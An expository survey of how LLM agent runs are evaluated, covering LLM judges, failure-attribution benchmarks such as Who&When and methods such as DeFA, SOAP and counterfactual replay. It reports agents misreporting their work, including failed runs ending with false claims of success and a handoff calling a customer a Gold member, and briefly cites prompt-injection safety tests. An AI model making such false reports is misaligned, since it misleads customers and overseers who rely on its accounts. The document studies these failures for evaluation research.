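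In one airline run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but still called her a Gold member in its summary when it transferred the case to a human colleague, who could have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to. The run received full marks because the database was unchanged, as expected. In another run, the agent booked the correct flight but told the customer that it left at 5 p.m., when the tool had returned 11 p.m.

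GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own, with access to the policy and the correct solution. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 flagged successes in the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94 to 95 percent of them. This supports the flags but doesn't measure how many violations GPT-5 missed. The violations also varied in seriousness, from leaving out an exception when explaining a policy to making an unauthorized payment, but either one disqualified a run.

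End-state checks can also penalize good work. One customer wanted to cancel or change a ticket, but the policy allowed neither. The agent refused and offered to book a new flight, which the policy permitted. The customer accepted, but the simulation ended before the agent could make the booking, and the run passed. The booking would have made the run fail, because the expected database contained no new reservation.

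Human labels support the same conclusion. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps from 1,000 real agent runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. Depending on the benchmark, 4 to 14 percent of the steps were incorrect in successful runs and 32 to 65 percent in failed runs. These figures include later steps that the experts marked as incorrect because they depended on an uncorrected error. In the revenue example, the experts would mark the subtraction in step 4 as incorrect, even though the arithmetic is right. Fan and colleagues also tested 20 language models on the same steps. The models called steps correct too often and often confused harmless exploration with error.

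### Failed runs that claim success

An agent can also fail and report that it succeeded. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 runs from *tau2-bench*, the successor to *tau-bench*. In 45 percent of failed airline runs and 48 percent of failed retail runs, the agent's last message claimed that it had completed an action. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently, the figure was only 3 percent. (There was only one such set of tasks, so the difference may have other causes.)

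Five language model judges tried to tell these false successes from real ones. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt, even when given the task's full specification and the list of expected actions.

The judges seem to have relied on the agent's tone. Among failed runs, they rated those that ended with a confident claim as more likely to be complete than those in which the agent admitted failure. Mohammadi's step judge had a related weakness, accepting invented promises that nothing in the record supported.

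A simple classifier based on the frequency of words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. Reviewers who checked the 10 percent of runs it rated most suspicious would find 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent if they used the best LLM judge. Half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms. It had also learned the vocabulary of particular tasks, and its score fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. Advani recommends using such classifiers to choose which runs to review, and checking the environment directly where mistakes are serious.

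A direct check of an agent's claim may be easier to build than a benchmark's scoring system. *tau2-bench* scores a run against the correct final state, which someone has to work out in advance for each task. A company that only wants to test the claim "your refund has been processed" can look for the refund in its payment system without deciding whether the customer should have received one.

### From planted faults to ordinary work

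Mohammadi's results come from two small models, which are weak by the standards of late 2026, so we can infer little about the best current judges from the step judge's errors. The result for the reply-only judge doesn't depend on the model, because no judge can detect a fault that leaves its input unchanged unless it is given more evidence.

Each faulty run also had only one planted fault, while real mistakes often lead to others. In 75 runs, the planting gave the step judge an extra clue, a visible contradiction between the payment and the reply. The agent had paid more than the authorized refund, but the reply still stated the authorized amount. When Qwen2.5 14B acted as the agent, all 20 of its replies about refunds stated the amount it had actually paid.

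That model handled 60 cases in total. The rules and the end-state check found faults in 13, all of them early stops. A rerun of the step judge flagged only 6 of the 13, although it had caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops. In the seven runs it missed, the agent had stopped after looking up the order and written a reply that sounded like a resolution. The planted early stops all used the same holding message, so they had not tested the judge on replies like these. The sample is small, and the same model served as agent and judge, but the result suggests that a judge that catches planted faults may still miss the faults agents actually make.

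All these tests also depend on written standards, such as a refund procedure, an airline's policy or the correct dose for a laboratory result. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect breaches of norms that experts follow but haven't written down. LLM judges can assess some things that require judgment, such as the quality of a text. In *Claw-Eval*, they gave exactly the same score as human reviewers on 95 percent of 300 sampled items of this kind, but the researchers had written the scoring criteria in advance. For the research agents described earlier, nobody had written down when an experiment is too weak to justify dropping a hypothesis.

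## Locating the step that caused a failure

Once a check has shown that a run failed, a developer who wants to fix the agent has to find where it went wrong. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. This is narrower than finding every bad step, since some steps are wrong only because they depend on an earlier error. It also differs from naming a type of failure, as Cemri and colleagues' 14 categories do, because a developer can know the type without knowing which step to change.

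### The decisive error step

Most research on the problem follows the definition in Who&When, a benchmark that appeared in 2025. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Take a failed run, replace the action at step t with a correct one, and let the later steps adapt to the change. Call the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. Step t is decisive if

Z(τ) = 0 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 1

and the answer is the earliest wrong step that meets this condition:

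t* = min { t : aₜ is wrong and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 1 }

The responsible agent is the one that acted at t*.

If the company in the revenue example had paid 0.5 million in refunds in the third quarter of 2026, the correct answer would be 11.5 million, and the agent's answer of 12.0 million would be a failure. Steps 1 and 2 were correct. If the query at step 3 had used the right year, it would have returned 0.5 million, the subtraction would have given 11.5 million, and the run would have succeeded, so step 3 is decisive. Changing the final report to "11.5 million" would also have made the run succeed. The definition uses the earliest such step because otherwise the final answer would count as a cause of almost every failure.

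Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm had assembled the team of agents, and the other 58 came from a hand-crafted system. Three experts spent more than 80 hours in total labeling the runs. Each was unsure about roughly 15 to 30 percent of the cases, and they did not always agree when they discussed the doubtful ones. Labeling was difficult partly because the definition refers to a run that never happened, which the experts had to imagine. The logs also omit the text each agent received, a problem that Chen and colleagues set out to fix.

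### Three simple methods and their early results

The Who&When researchers tested three ways of using a language model as the judge:

- All at once: the judge reads the task and the whole log, then names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the judge reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers the decisive error.
- Binary search: the judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on until one step is left.

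The best accuracy was 53.5 percent for identifying the agent that caused the failure and 14.2 percent for identifying the step. These figures are from 2025, and developers have since replaced the models tested.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a second benchmark from the same year, gave a similar impression. It contains 148 traces of agents answering research questions or fixing software, in which human annotators marked 841 errors, an average of 5.68 per trace. The judge had to find and categorize every error. The best of eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 percent.

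An error counts toward that score only if the judge gets both its category and its location right. On location alone, the same model scored 55 percent on the research questions and 24 percent on the software tasks. Length was part of the problem, since the software traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens and three of the eight models could not process them at all.

### Tracing an error through the run

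An error often becomes visible only when a later step uses its result. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces DeFA, a four-stage method in which a language model maps how the steps depend on one another before choosing the one that caused the failure.

1. Link the steps. The model works out the system's conventions, such as how a tool request pairs with its result, and a program uses these rules to connect steps. The model then adds a link wherever a later step uses something from an earlier one.
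2. Collect suspects. The model examines every step and lists those that may have broken a requirement of the task.
3. Trace the suspects. For each one, the model looks for its sources and for later steps that repeated, worsened or corrected its effects. Steps that turn up in this search join the list.
4. Choose. The model compares the candidates. It considers whether a correct action was possible at each point, and whether taking it would have turned the failure into a success.

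DeFA splits a long run into segments and has the model read each segment in full, alongside summaries of the others.

One of the Who&When failures shows why the links matter. The agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common, and the correct answer was six.

| Step | What happened | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | An agent called WebSurfer retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* tenth in the domestic ranking and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it | The right information |
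| 16 | An agent called Assistant put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the domestic top ten, left out *Demon Slayer* and found five shared films | The mistake |
| 19 | The system gave five as its answer | A repetition of the mistake |

The failure is most visible at step 19, where the wrong answer appears. A judge that tends to blame web searches might instead choose step 12. DeFA's graph connects the steps as 12 → 16 → 19, which leads the model to compare the table from step 12 with how Assistant used it at step 16. The table was correct, but Assistant left *Demon Slayer* out of its count. Including it would have made the count six, and step 19 would have given the right answer. DeFA chose step 16, as the human experts had.

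Deng and colleagues compared DeFA with seven other methods on all 184 Who&When runs and on 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the eight methods, all using the model GLM-5.2.

| Method | Who&When, agent | Who&When, exact step | Who&When, within three steps | Who&When Pro, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.5 | 17.9 | 68.5 | 69.7 |
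| Step by step | 46.7 | 27.2 | 60.9 | 69.0 |
| Binary search | 54.9 | 31.5 | 60.9 | 64.3 |
| ErrorProbe | 59.8 | 43.5 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 | 71.7 | 80.3 |

ErrorProbe also traces backward from visible symptoms and has several agents propose and check explanations. Every row uses the same model, so the gap between 17.9 and 52.7 percent comes from the method. DeFA also had the highest exact-step accuracy with the two other models tested.

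DeFA's advantage nearly disappears if an answer within three steps of the right one counts as correct. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the all-at-once judge was slightly ahead by that standard, at 72.8 percent against 69.0. So the all-at-once judge usually gets close to the right step, and DeFA mainly helps identify the exact one. That precision is very useful to a program that has to restart the run from one exact point, but adds little for a person who intends to read the surrounding steps anyway.

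Some evidence suggests that the diagnoses are useful as well as accurate. When Deng and colleagues fed them into a system that writes reusable advice for agents, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's usual procedure.

Errors are harder to locate when a run is wrong but consistent. If an agent misreads the task at the start, every later step may fit the misreading. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has a model describe how the task should go before it sees the intermediate steps. The model then looks for departures from that description and traces which ones affected the final answer. Step accuracy was 46.0 percent on the automatically assembled Who&When systems and 29.1 percent on the hand-crafted ones. An earlier method that builds a causal graph scored 37.3 and 17.0 percent with the same models.

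DeFA and FALAT both end by having a model judge from the transcript whether a correction would have rescued the run, without running the corrected version.

### Errors that researchers inject

Who&When's labels depend on experts' opinions about what would have happened. *Who&When Pro* (2026) gets its labels from an experiment instead. The researchers replayed a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, added an instruction to the agent's prompt that made it commit an error there, and let the run continue. They kept the result only if the task now failed. They knew which step was responsible because they had caused the error.

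This method produced 12,326 failed runs involving text, images or video, far more than experts could label by hand. According to *ReCast* (2026), which describes how to find faulty steps from a model's hidden states, the errors fall into 18 types, including mistakes in planning, tool use and checking.

Scores on the new benchmark are much higher. With GLM-5.2, the all-at-once judge found the exact step in 69.7 percent of the Pro runs, compared with 17.9 percent on Who&When. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". The scores may be higher because injected errors are easier to find than natural ones.

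*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested whether a step's wording gives away an injected error. A simple classifier, trained on the words in each step, scored each step separately and picked the most suspicious one in the run. It found the injected error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games about household tasks. GPT-4.1, reading the whole run, found 58.8 percent of those errors. In 3,276 runs of a second system, smolagents, the classifier found 95.2 percent of the injected errors from the agent's reasoning alone.

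A classifier like this can't check a step against earlier ones, which attribution is supposed to require. In one ALFAgent run, the agent declared that a book was ready to be placed although it hadn't found one. A reader would normally recognize this mistake only by knowing that an earlier step had recorded that the book wasn't there, but the classifier picked out the step without that information. The wording may have made the mistake obvious, or the injection may have left traces in the text. Xu and Gao's tests do not distinguish between these explanations.

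A second giveaway was clearly an accident of how the researchers built the benchmark. After the injected step, the ALFAgent runs continued without any written reasoning. One could therefore identify the injected step in 310 of the 311 runs by choosing the last step that had reasoning, without reading the text.

Judges trained on the benchmark's labels learned this pattern. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models, which then scored between 99.7 and 100 percent. When they filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the smaller model lost about 98 points and the larger one between 31 and 36. The same change lowered the scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, by at most 9 points. A developer who chose a judge by its benchmark score would have picked one that fails on ordinary runs, where the agent keeps reasoning after its mistake.

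It is less clear whether injected errors are easier to locate for a judge without this training. Xu and Gao tested several methods on 108 injected and 55 natural failures from another benchmark, AFTraj. The figures are the percentages of failures in which each method identified the right step.

| Method | Injected | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads the words of one step | 65.7 | 20.0 |
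| Classifier that reads a model's hidden states | 77.8 | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1 | 54.5 |

The trained classifiers did far better on injected errors than on natural ones. The language models showed no consistent difference, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better on natural errors. The mix of tasks also differed between the two groups, since all the coding failures were injected and most of the natural failures came from tool-using agents. Among tool-using agents, the word classifier's advantage on injected errors shrank from 46 points to 12.5, which could be due to chance. But in a larger test on such agents, a step's words helped identify injected errors, though not natural ones, beyond what its position and format revealed.

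Easier errors are therefore only one possible reason for the high scores on Who&When Pro. The two benchmarks use different tasks and agent systems, and Pro accepts more than one answer for some runs. Pro's labels are also less open to dispute. On Who&When, a judge can make a reasonable choice and still be marked wrong because the experts chose differently.

Researchers who use injected errors can at least remove the obvious clues. *BLADE* (2026), which studies the information that attribution methods use, deletes the benchmark's records of where errors were injected before giving a run to any method.

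### Learning without labeled steps

Experts' labels are expensive and injected errors may teach the wrong lesson, so some researchers train attribution models on runs in which nobody has marked the faulty step. (*AgenTracer* takes the opposite approach, training a small model on labels produced by injecting faults and by re-running failed attempts with changes.)

Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, use only successful runs, which a company collects anyway. Their method, OAT, turns each step into a list of numbers hₜ, taken from the hidden states of a language model that reads the run. A small network learns how these numbers normally develop over a successful run. When it reads a failed run, it produces an expected value ĥₜ for each step, and the step's anomaly score is the squared distance between the two:

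eₜ = ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖²

OAT treats the steps with the highest scores as the likely causes of the failure. Yeh and colleagues trained it on about 80 successful runs of a tool-using agent and tested it on 88 failed ones. Its F1 score was 0.44, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was a weak baseline, since choosing steps at random scored 0.26. Two standard anomaly detectors that score each step separately reached 0.41, so modeling the run as a whole added only a small gain.

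OAT transferred fairly well to Who&When, whose tasks and agents it had not seen in training. The three steps it ranked most suspicious included the decisive one in 45 percent of runs. It takes about a second per run, most of it spent extracting the hidden states. Because OAT looks for unusual steps, it can flag correct steps that are unusual and miss errors that look ordinary. In some of the runs the researchers examined, it missed the original error and flagged a problem only when the failure became explicit in the text.

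*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem downstream contamination. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent's failed attempts to recover over the following steps looked worse than the click itself.

Their method, SOAP, learns from failed runs. Most steps even in a failed run are ordinary, so the method finds patterns common to the whole collection and gives a high score, S, to steps that match them poorly. It then passes suspicion backward. A model's attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier piece of text, provides an estimate w of how strongly each later step depends on each earlier one. The final score of step i is

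S̃ᵢ = Sᵢ + γBᵢ

where Bᵢ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how much they depend on step i, and γ sets how much this counts. The invented numbers below show the effect for a wrong click, the page it opened and a failed retry. They assume that γ is 1, that the page depends only on the click, and that the retry depends 80 percent on the click and 20 percent on the page.

| Step | Own score S | Later evidence B | Total |
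|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong click | 0.70 | (1 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.90) / 1.8 = 0.51 | 1.21 |
| Irrelevant page | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Failed retry | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

Judged separately, the retry is the most suspicious step. Once the later evidence counts toward its sources, the click comes first.

SOAP, using a model with 9 billion parameters, found the exact step in 47.6 percent of the Who&When failures from automatically assembled systems and 34.5 percent of those from hand-crafted systems. OAT scored 16.7 and 10.1 percent on the same test, although Yeh and colleagues designed it to flag a set of steps rather than a single one. ErrorProbe with the much larger GPT-4o scored 38.6 and 21.8 percent. GPT-4o beat SOAP on one group of runs from Chen and colleagues' collection, 28.3 percent to 23.2 percent.

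SOAP does use some step labels. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labels on a fifth of the runs to choose settings such as γ and which layers of the model to read. The test set for the hand-crafted systems also had only 29 runs, so 34.5 percent is ten correct answers.

### Failures with several causes

All the exact-step scores rely on each failure having one right answer. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that many failures don't. They had three experts independently examine every step of 289 runs and mark any that contributed to the failure, which took about 346 hours in total. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2 percent were marked by all three, and 56.1 percent by just one.

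The experts disagree partly because they have different ideas of how the task should have gone. An expert who expects an agent to search the web first will call an early attempt to write code a mistake, while one who thinks either approach is fine will look for the error in a later step. For this reason, In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them, and score a judge by how closely its own ranking matches. A perfect ranking scores 1. On hand-crafted systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and random choice scored 0.13. On automatically assembled systems, whose runs were much shorter, Claude scored 0.79 and random choice scored 0.31.

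In and colleagues conclude that language models are better at attribution than Who&When suggested, and that the benchmark was at fault for requiring a single answer. The first claim is plausible, but the comparison is loose because scoring a ranking gives partial credit where exact matching gives none. The experts could also mark any number of steps, and they did not apply Who&When's test of whether one correction would have made the run succeed. They may have disagreed partly about how serious a mistake had to be to count, which could happen even if each run had a single decisive step.

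Labels that mark only the first mistake can be just as inconsistent. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares labels from several sources for the same failed coding runs. For one run, two sources chose step 12, one chose step 52, one chose step 58, and three found no mistake. For another, all seven chose a step between 21 and 23. So some failures are easy for nearly every source to locate, and an average accuracy hides how much the runs differ.

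More fundamentally, the definition itself can fail when a run contains two independent errors. Suppose the revenue agent also left a month out of its sales query at step 2, so it found sales of 8.0 million instead of 12.0 million, and still missed the 0.5 million in refunds at step 3.

| Correction | Reported net revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 million | Wrong |
| Step 2 only | 12.0 million | Wrong |
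| Step 3 only | 7.5 million | Wrong |
| Steps 2 and 3 | 11.5 million | Right |

Neither error is decisive, because correcting one leaves the other in place. If a step can be replaced with anything, the earliest step whose replacement would make the run succeed may be the final report, which only repeated a figure from the step before. If the replacement has to use the figures available at that point, replacing any single step would not make the run succeed.

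Rafi and colleagues avoid this by looking for the smallest set of steps that would produce the right output if all of them were corrected. They exclude steps that merely pass information along, so here the set would be steps 2 and 3. A single decisive step is the special case in which the set has one member. Yeh and colleagues count a step as contributing to the failure if it was wrong, nothing later corrected it, and it affected the outcome, even if correcting it would not have made the run succeed.

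Runs with several errors are probably common, given that TRAIL's annotators found more than five per trace. *ParaRecover* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make several tool calls at once, includes a level where runs contain errors from different rounds that can jointly cause the failure. But most attribution benchmarks still require a single step as the answer, and developers of new methods often choose their data to match. CoEvo-RSI kept only training runs that contained a single error.

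Sets of steps are harder to check than single steps. If ten steps look suspicious, there are 10 possible single corrections but 45 possible pairs. A reader can only estimate what effect each correction would have had, because a transcript can't establish that a step caused the failure.

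## Testing a suspected cause by re-running the agent

A developer can test a suspected cause by restoring the run to the step in question, changing the action and letting the agent continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that any claim that something in an agent's history caused its behavior needs this kind of evidence. Someone who labels a finished transcript just by reading it can't distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure.

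ActBench is a collection of 24,000 safety-test runs in which malicious content could reach an agent through several channels. Of the successful attacks that could be classified, 84.9 percent came through the responses of online services. That share doesn't show that the channel is especially dangerous, because 84.6 percent of the classified tasks used it. After adjustment for the type of attack and behavior, the odds ratio was 1.15, with a 95 percent interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data showed no clear difference between channels.

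### Counterfactual replay step by step

Suppose we suspect that the agent in the revenue example copied its answer from the draft slide. Counterfactual replay tests this in five stages.

1. Restore the environment state sₜ and the process state pₜ to a chosen moment, here just before the final report.
2. Check that the restored system behaves like the original.
3. Make two copies of the context zₜ, the text the agent sees. Leave one as it was, and change only the suspected cause in the other, so that the slide reads 13.0 million instead of 12.0.
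4. Let the same agent continue several times from each copy.
5. Compare the results.

If Y is 1 when the agent reports the figure on the altered slide and 0 otherwise, the effect of the edit is the difference between two averages:

Effect = E[Y | sₜ, pₜ, z′ₜ] − E[Y | sₜ, pₜ, zₜ]

where z′ₜ is the edited context. If the agent reports 13.0 million in nine of ten edited runs and in none of ten unedited ones, it is probably copying the slide. If it reports 12.0 million every time, it probably isn't. Replay can therefore supply the changed circumstances that a judgment about intent requires.

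This comparison measures the effect of changing what the agent is shown without changing its environment, so the edited history and the environment can conflict. An agent that reopened the slide would still find 12.0 million in the file, so the experimenter should change the file as well. The conflict is worse if the original error altered the environment. In the duplicate-refund example, a repaired history might show one $40 payment while the customer's account holds $80. To measure the full effect of such an error, the experimenter has to restore the run to a point before the error happened.

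The agent also has to redo the steps that follow the repaired one. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), which studies agents that answer questions through a series of searches, distinguishes between repairing one search while keeping the later results and repairing it while letting the agent redo the later searches. Only the second method shows whether the repair would have changed the rest of the agent's search.

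### Four ways to edit a history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp sort the possible edits into four classes. The table shows each class applied to the failed version of the revenue example, in which the company had paid 0.5 million in refunds but the agent searched the wrong year.

| Edit | Change to the history | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired history | Replace the faulty query and its result with the correct ones | Whether the error in the history leads to the wrong total |
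| Changed source | Keep the faulty query word for word, but attribute it to an earlier agent | Whether the agent would correct somebody else's mistake |
| Length-matched placebo | Replace the earlier steps with harmless text of the same length and number of turns | Whether length matters more than content |
| Injected error | Insert the faulty query into a run that used the right year | Whether the error is enough to cause a failure |

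Pakhomov and Nijkamp review earlier experiments that used similar edits. Xiao and colleagues studied chatbots with a stored memory, and repaired the user's question, the memory or both before continuing the conversation. Sinha and colleagues replayed the hundredth turn of an arithmetic task after inserting errors into the history at controlled rates. Liu and colleagues studied repeated games in which players can cooperate or exploit each other. When the researchers replaced most of an 80-round history with invented cooperative rounds, one model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9 to 97.4 percent. The history stayed the same length, so length alone did not explain the earlier lack of cooperation. The effect was smaller for weaker models.

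### The same mistake from different sources

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested the effect of changing a mistake's source. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning on a math or logic problem, and kept only the problems where the model continued without correcting it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some conditions, they also repeated the claim as a user's message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory. A program checked that the wording was identical, byte for byte.

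The table shows how often the model explicitly called the claim wrong, in percent. Each row covers 30 problems.

| Model and task | Only in its own reasoning | Also from a user | Also from a tool | Also in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, math | 17 | 43 | 43 | 70 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, math | 0 | 60 | 3 | 87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0 | 93 | 27 | 77 |
| GPT-4o, math | 40 | 90 | 87 | 83 |
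| Claude Sonnet 4, math | 53 | 93 | 90 | 93 |

At least one outside source made a statistically significant difference in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Repeating the claim might have helped by drawing attention to it, so the researchers also repeated it inside the model's own reasoning. That raised the correction rate by only 7 percentage points. Presenting the copy as memory instead raised it by another 47 percentage points.

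These results suggest that an agent can often recognize a mistake of its own that it leaves uncorrected, and that the label on the text affects whether it objects. However, the models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the problems were short exercises with no environment to restore. The final answers also hardly improved, because the models had often worked out the right value without mentioning the wrong one.

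### Checking the restored state

Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask experimenters to measure whether a restored state matches the original, rather than assume it does. Their measure, a "replay certificate", is the rate of agreement between restored runs and a separately executed reference run. They showed why it is needed with an experiment in AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment whose tools can be set to fail at random.

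A fixed program chose every action, so differences between runs could not come from a language model. The researchers took snapshots of 24 states and used a hash, a short code computed from the saved data, to confirm that every restored copy matched its snapshot. They started each restored copy with the same random seed as the original run and compared what happened next. The table shows how many of the 24 states had runs that differed.

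| Comparison | Tools fail 5% of the time | Tools fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Restored copy with the live run | 9 | 20 |
| State rebuilt by repeating the earlier actions, with the live run | 0 | 0 |
| Restored copy that includes the random stream's position, with the live run | 0 | 0 |
| Final scores in any comparison | 0 | 0 |

The snapshots did not include the position in the random number stream. Suppose a seed produces the sequence "succeed, succeed, fail". If the original run made two tool calls before the snapshot, its next call fails. A restored copy starts the sequence again, so its next call succeeds. All five copies restart the sequence in the same way, so their results match. The hash couldn't reveal the problem because it covered only the saved data.

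The mismatch also did not show up in the final scores, because the program retried failed calls until they worked and so reached the same result whichever calls had failed. A developer who compared only final scores would have concluded that the snapshots were perfect. A language model might react to a failed call by giving up or choosing another tool, which could change the outcome. The experiment did not measure how often this would happen.

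The same researchers found another hidden fault in AppWorld, the simulated applications that Min and colleagues used to study compaction. When the researchers restored the applications' database files, the software kept using the old databases in its memory. It gave no error message, and they found the problem only by checking the restored data.

How closely a restored run must match the original depends on the claim. A claim about what would have happened in one particular run requires an exact replay. A claim about how often an agent fails after a certain error requires only that restored and original runs produce the same mix of outcomes.

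### Repair or luck

An agent may succeed on a second attempt without any correction. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) re-ran web tasks that three multi-agent systems had already attempted. Restarting from the beginning produced a success within three attempts for 6.9 percent of 536 failures. Of 54 originally successful runs, 39 also failed at least once in three re-runs.

In one of the repaired failures, the agent had to find the percentage of New Year's Eves on which it had snowed in Chicago. It didn't find the weather records in either the original run or the re-run. In the re-run, it still gave the accepted answer of 30 percent, with a note that the answer relied on general historical patterns, so the re-run passed without correcting the original problem.

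Luan and colleagues repaired 20.1 percent of the failures with a single correction at a suspicious step, compared with 3.7 percent when they intervened at a random step without specific advice. The correction therefore did more than give the agent another chance, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right step and how much came from the advice.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, subtract luck directly. Their benchmark asks a language model to diagnose a failed run in a simulated online shop and propose one replacement action. The software repeats the recorded actions up to that step and checks that every observation matches byte for byte. It then continues the run k times with the proposed action a′ and k times with the agent's original action aₜ, and the score is

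ρ(t, a′) = (successes with a′ − successes with aₜ) / k

In one run, an agent paid a customer the correct compensation but sent an incomplete email. The table shows three corrections that different models proposed, with five continuations on each side.

| Correction | Successes with the correction | Successes with the original action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 34: look up an order | 3 | 0 | +60 points |
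| Step 42: pay a larger refund | 0 | 3 | −60 points |
| Step 43: send a better email | 5 | 1 | +80 points |

Changing the refund led to worse results than leaving the agent alone, since it would often have written a satisfactory email anyway. The other two corrections both seem to have helped, so a successful repair doesn't show that the corrected error was the only cause. With only five continuations in each group, the difference at step 34 could easily be due to chance.

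Across the benchmark's 62 failures, runs that resumed from a random step with the original action succeeded 27.7 percent of the time. Counting every success as a repair would wrongly include these runs.

### DoVer, REFLECT and Causal Agent Replay

Several methods use replay to diagnose failures. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to confirm or reject a suspected cause. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the replay's result back into the diagnosis. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) has the agent make a decision again to test how much the outcome depends on it.

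| | DoVer | REFLECT | Causal Agent Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Edits a plan or an instruction to a sub-agent | Adds a repair message to the conversation | Draws an action again, or edits an action, observation, history or model |
| Comparison | The original failed run | Placebo messages and repairs at the wrong step | The outcome of the original run |
| Tests | Research, web and math tasks | Four benchmarks for locating errors | Two artificial models with known causes |
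| Measured match between restored and original runs | None | None | None |

DoVer splits a failed run wherever the agents made a new plan, because each plan may have failed for a different reason. A language model proposes a cause for each part and turns it into an edit. DoVer then restores the saved state and continues the run three times with the edit applied. It counts the suspected cause as validated if at least two of these runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents followed the edit in at least two runs but made little progress.

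In tests on 234 parts of failed research and web runs, the edits validated 49 suspected causes, partly validated 16 and refuted 46. In one refuted case, the language model had blamed a web-browsing agent for not finding a file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to do so again changed nothing.

The remaining 123 cases were inconclusive, mostly because the agents did not carry out the edit. One agent was told to jump to the bottom of a page but had no tool to do so. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three of the inconclusive cases. A failed replay may therefore mean that the agent couldn't use the correction. The researchers also did not continue unedited runs from the same points, so some causes may have been validated by luck.

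REFLECT picks a step it suspects is faulty, tests a repair there and uses any change in the outcome as evidence when revising its diagnosis. Lin and colleagues report that, on all four benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than other methods using the same model. It also tests placebo messages and repairs at the wrong step, which help separate the effects of a repair's content and location from the effect of intervening at all. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the paper doesn't explain how REFLECT restores the earlier state.

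Causal Agent Replay addresses the problem that resampling one step also gives the agent another chance at later steps. Suppose an agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, looks up the order, decides to pay, pays and writes a confirmation. Resampling the lookup may prevent the refund, but only because the agent then makes the decision again. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which resampling the action still has a clear effect. In this example, that is the decision to pay, because the agent is already committed by the next step.

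This rule can't divide responsibility between steps that cause a failure together. For that, Shah uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each step's contribution over all combinations of the others. In one test, a failure occurred only if two steps both went wrong, which each did 30 percent of the time when drawn again. Keeping one step's error raises the chance of failure from 0.09 to 0.30 if the other step is drawn again, and from 0.30 to 1 if the other error also stays. The average increase is

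(0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455

and the method's estimates for the two steps were 0.44 and 0.45. The calculation works when the causes are planted and the model is simple, but Shah does not test whether it finds the right steps in real agent runs.

### What replay costs

Testing each suspected cause requires several new runs. Restoring the 13-million-token research run at its midpoint and continuing it five times with an edit and five times without would use about 65 million more tokens. Five runs per side can reveal only large effects. Distinguishing a success rate of 50 percent from one of 70 percent takes about 93 runs per side, at the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power.

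Hosted models add variation of their own. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model on another company's servers, none of four comparisons produced the same text, whereas all 34 did on a system they controlled. The hosted sample is tiny, but Shah explains that a provider's arithmetic can vary with the number of requests it processes together, even at settings meant to remove randomness. Experimenters who use hosted models usually have to compare how often an outcome occurs over many runs.

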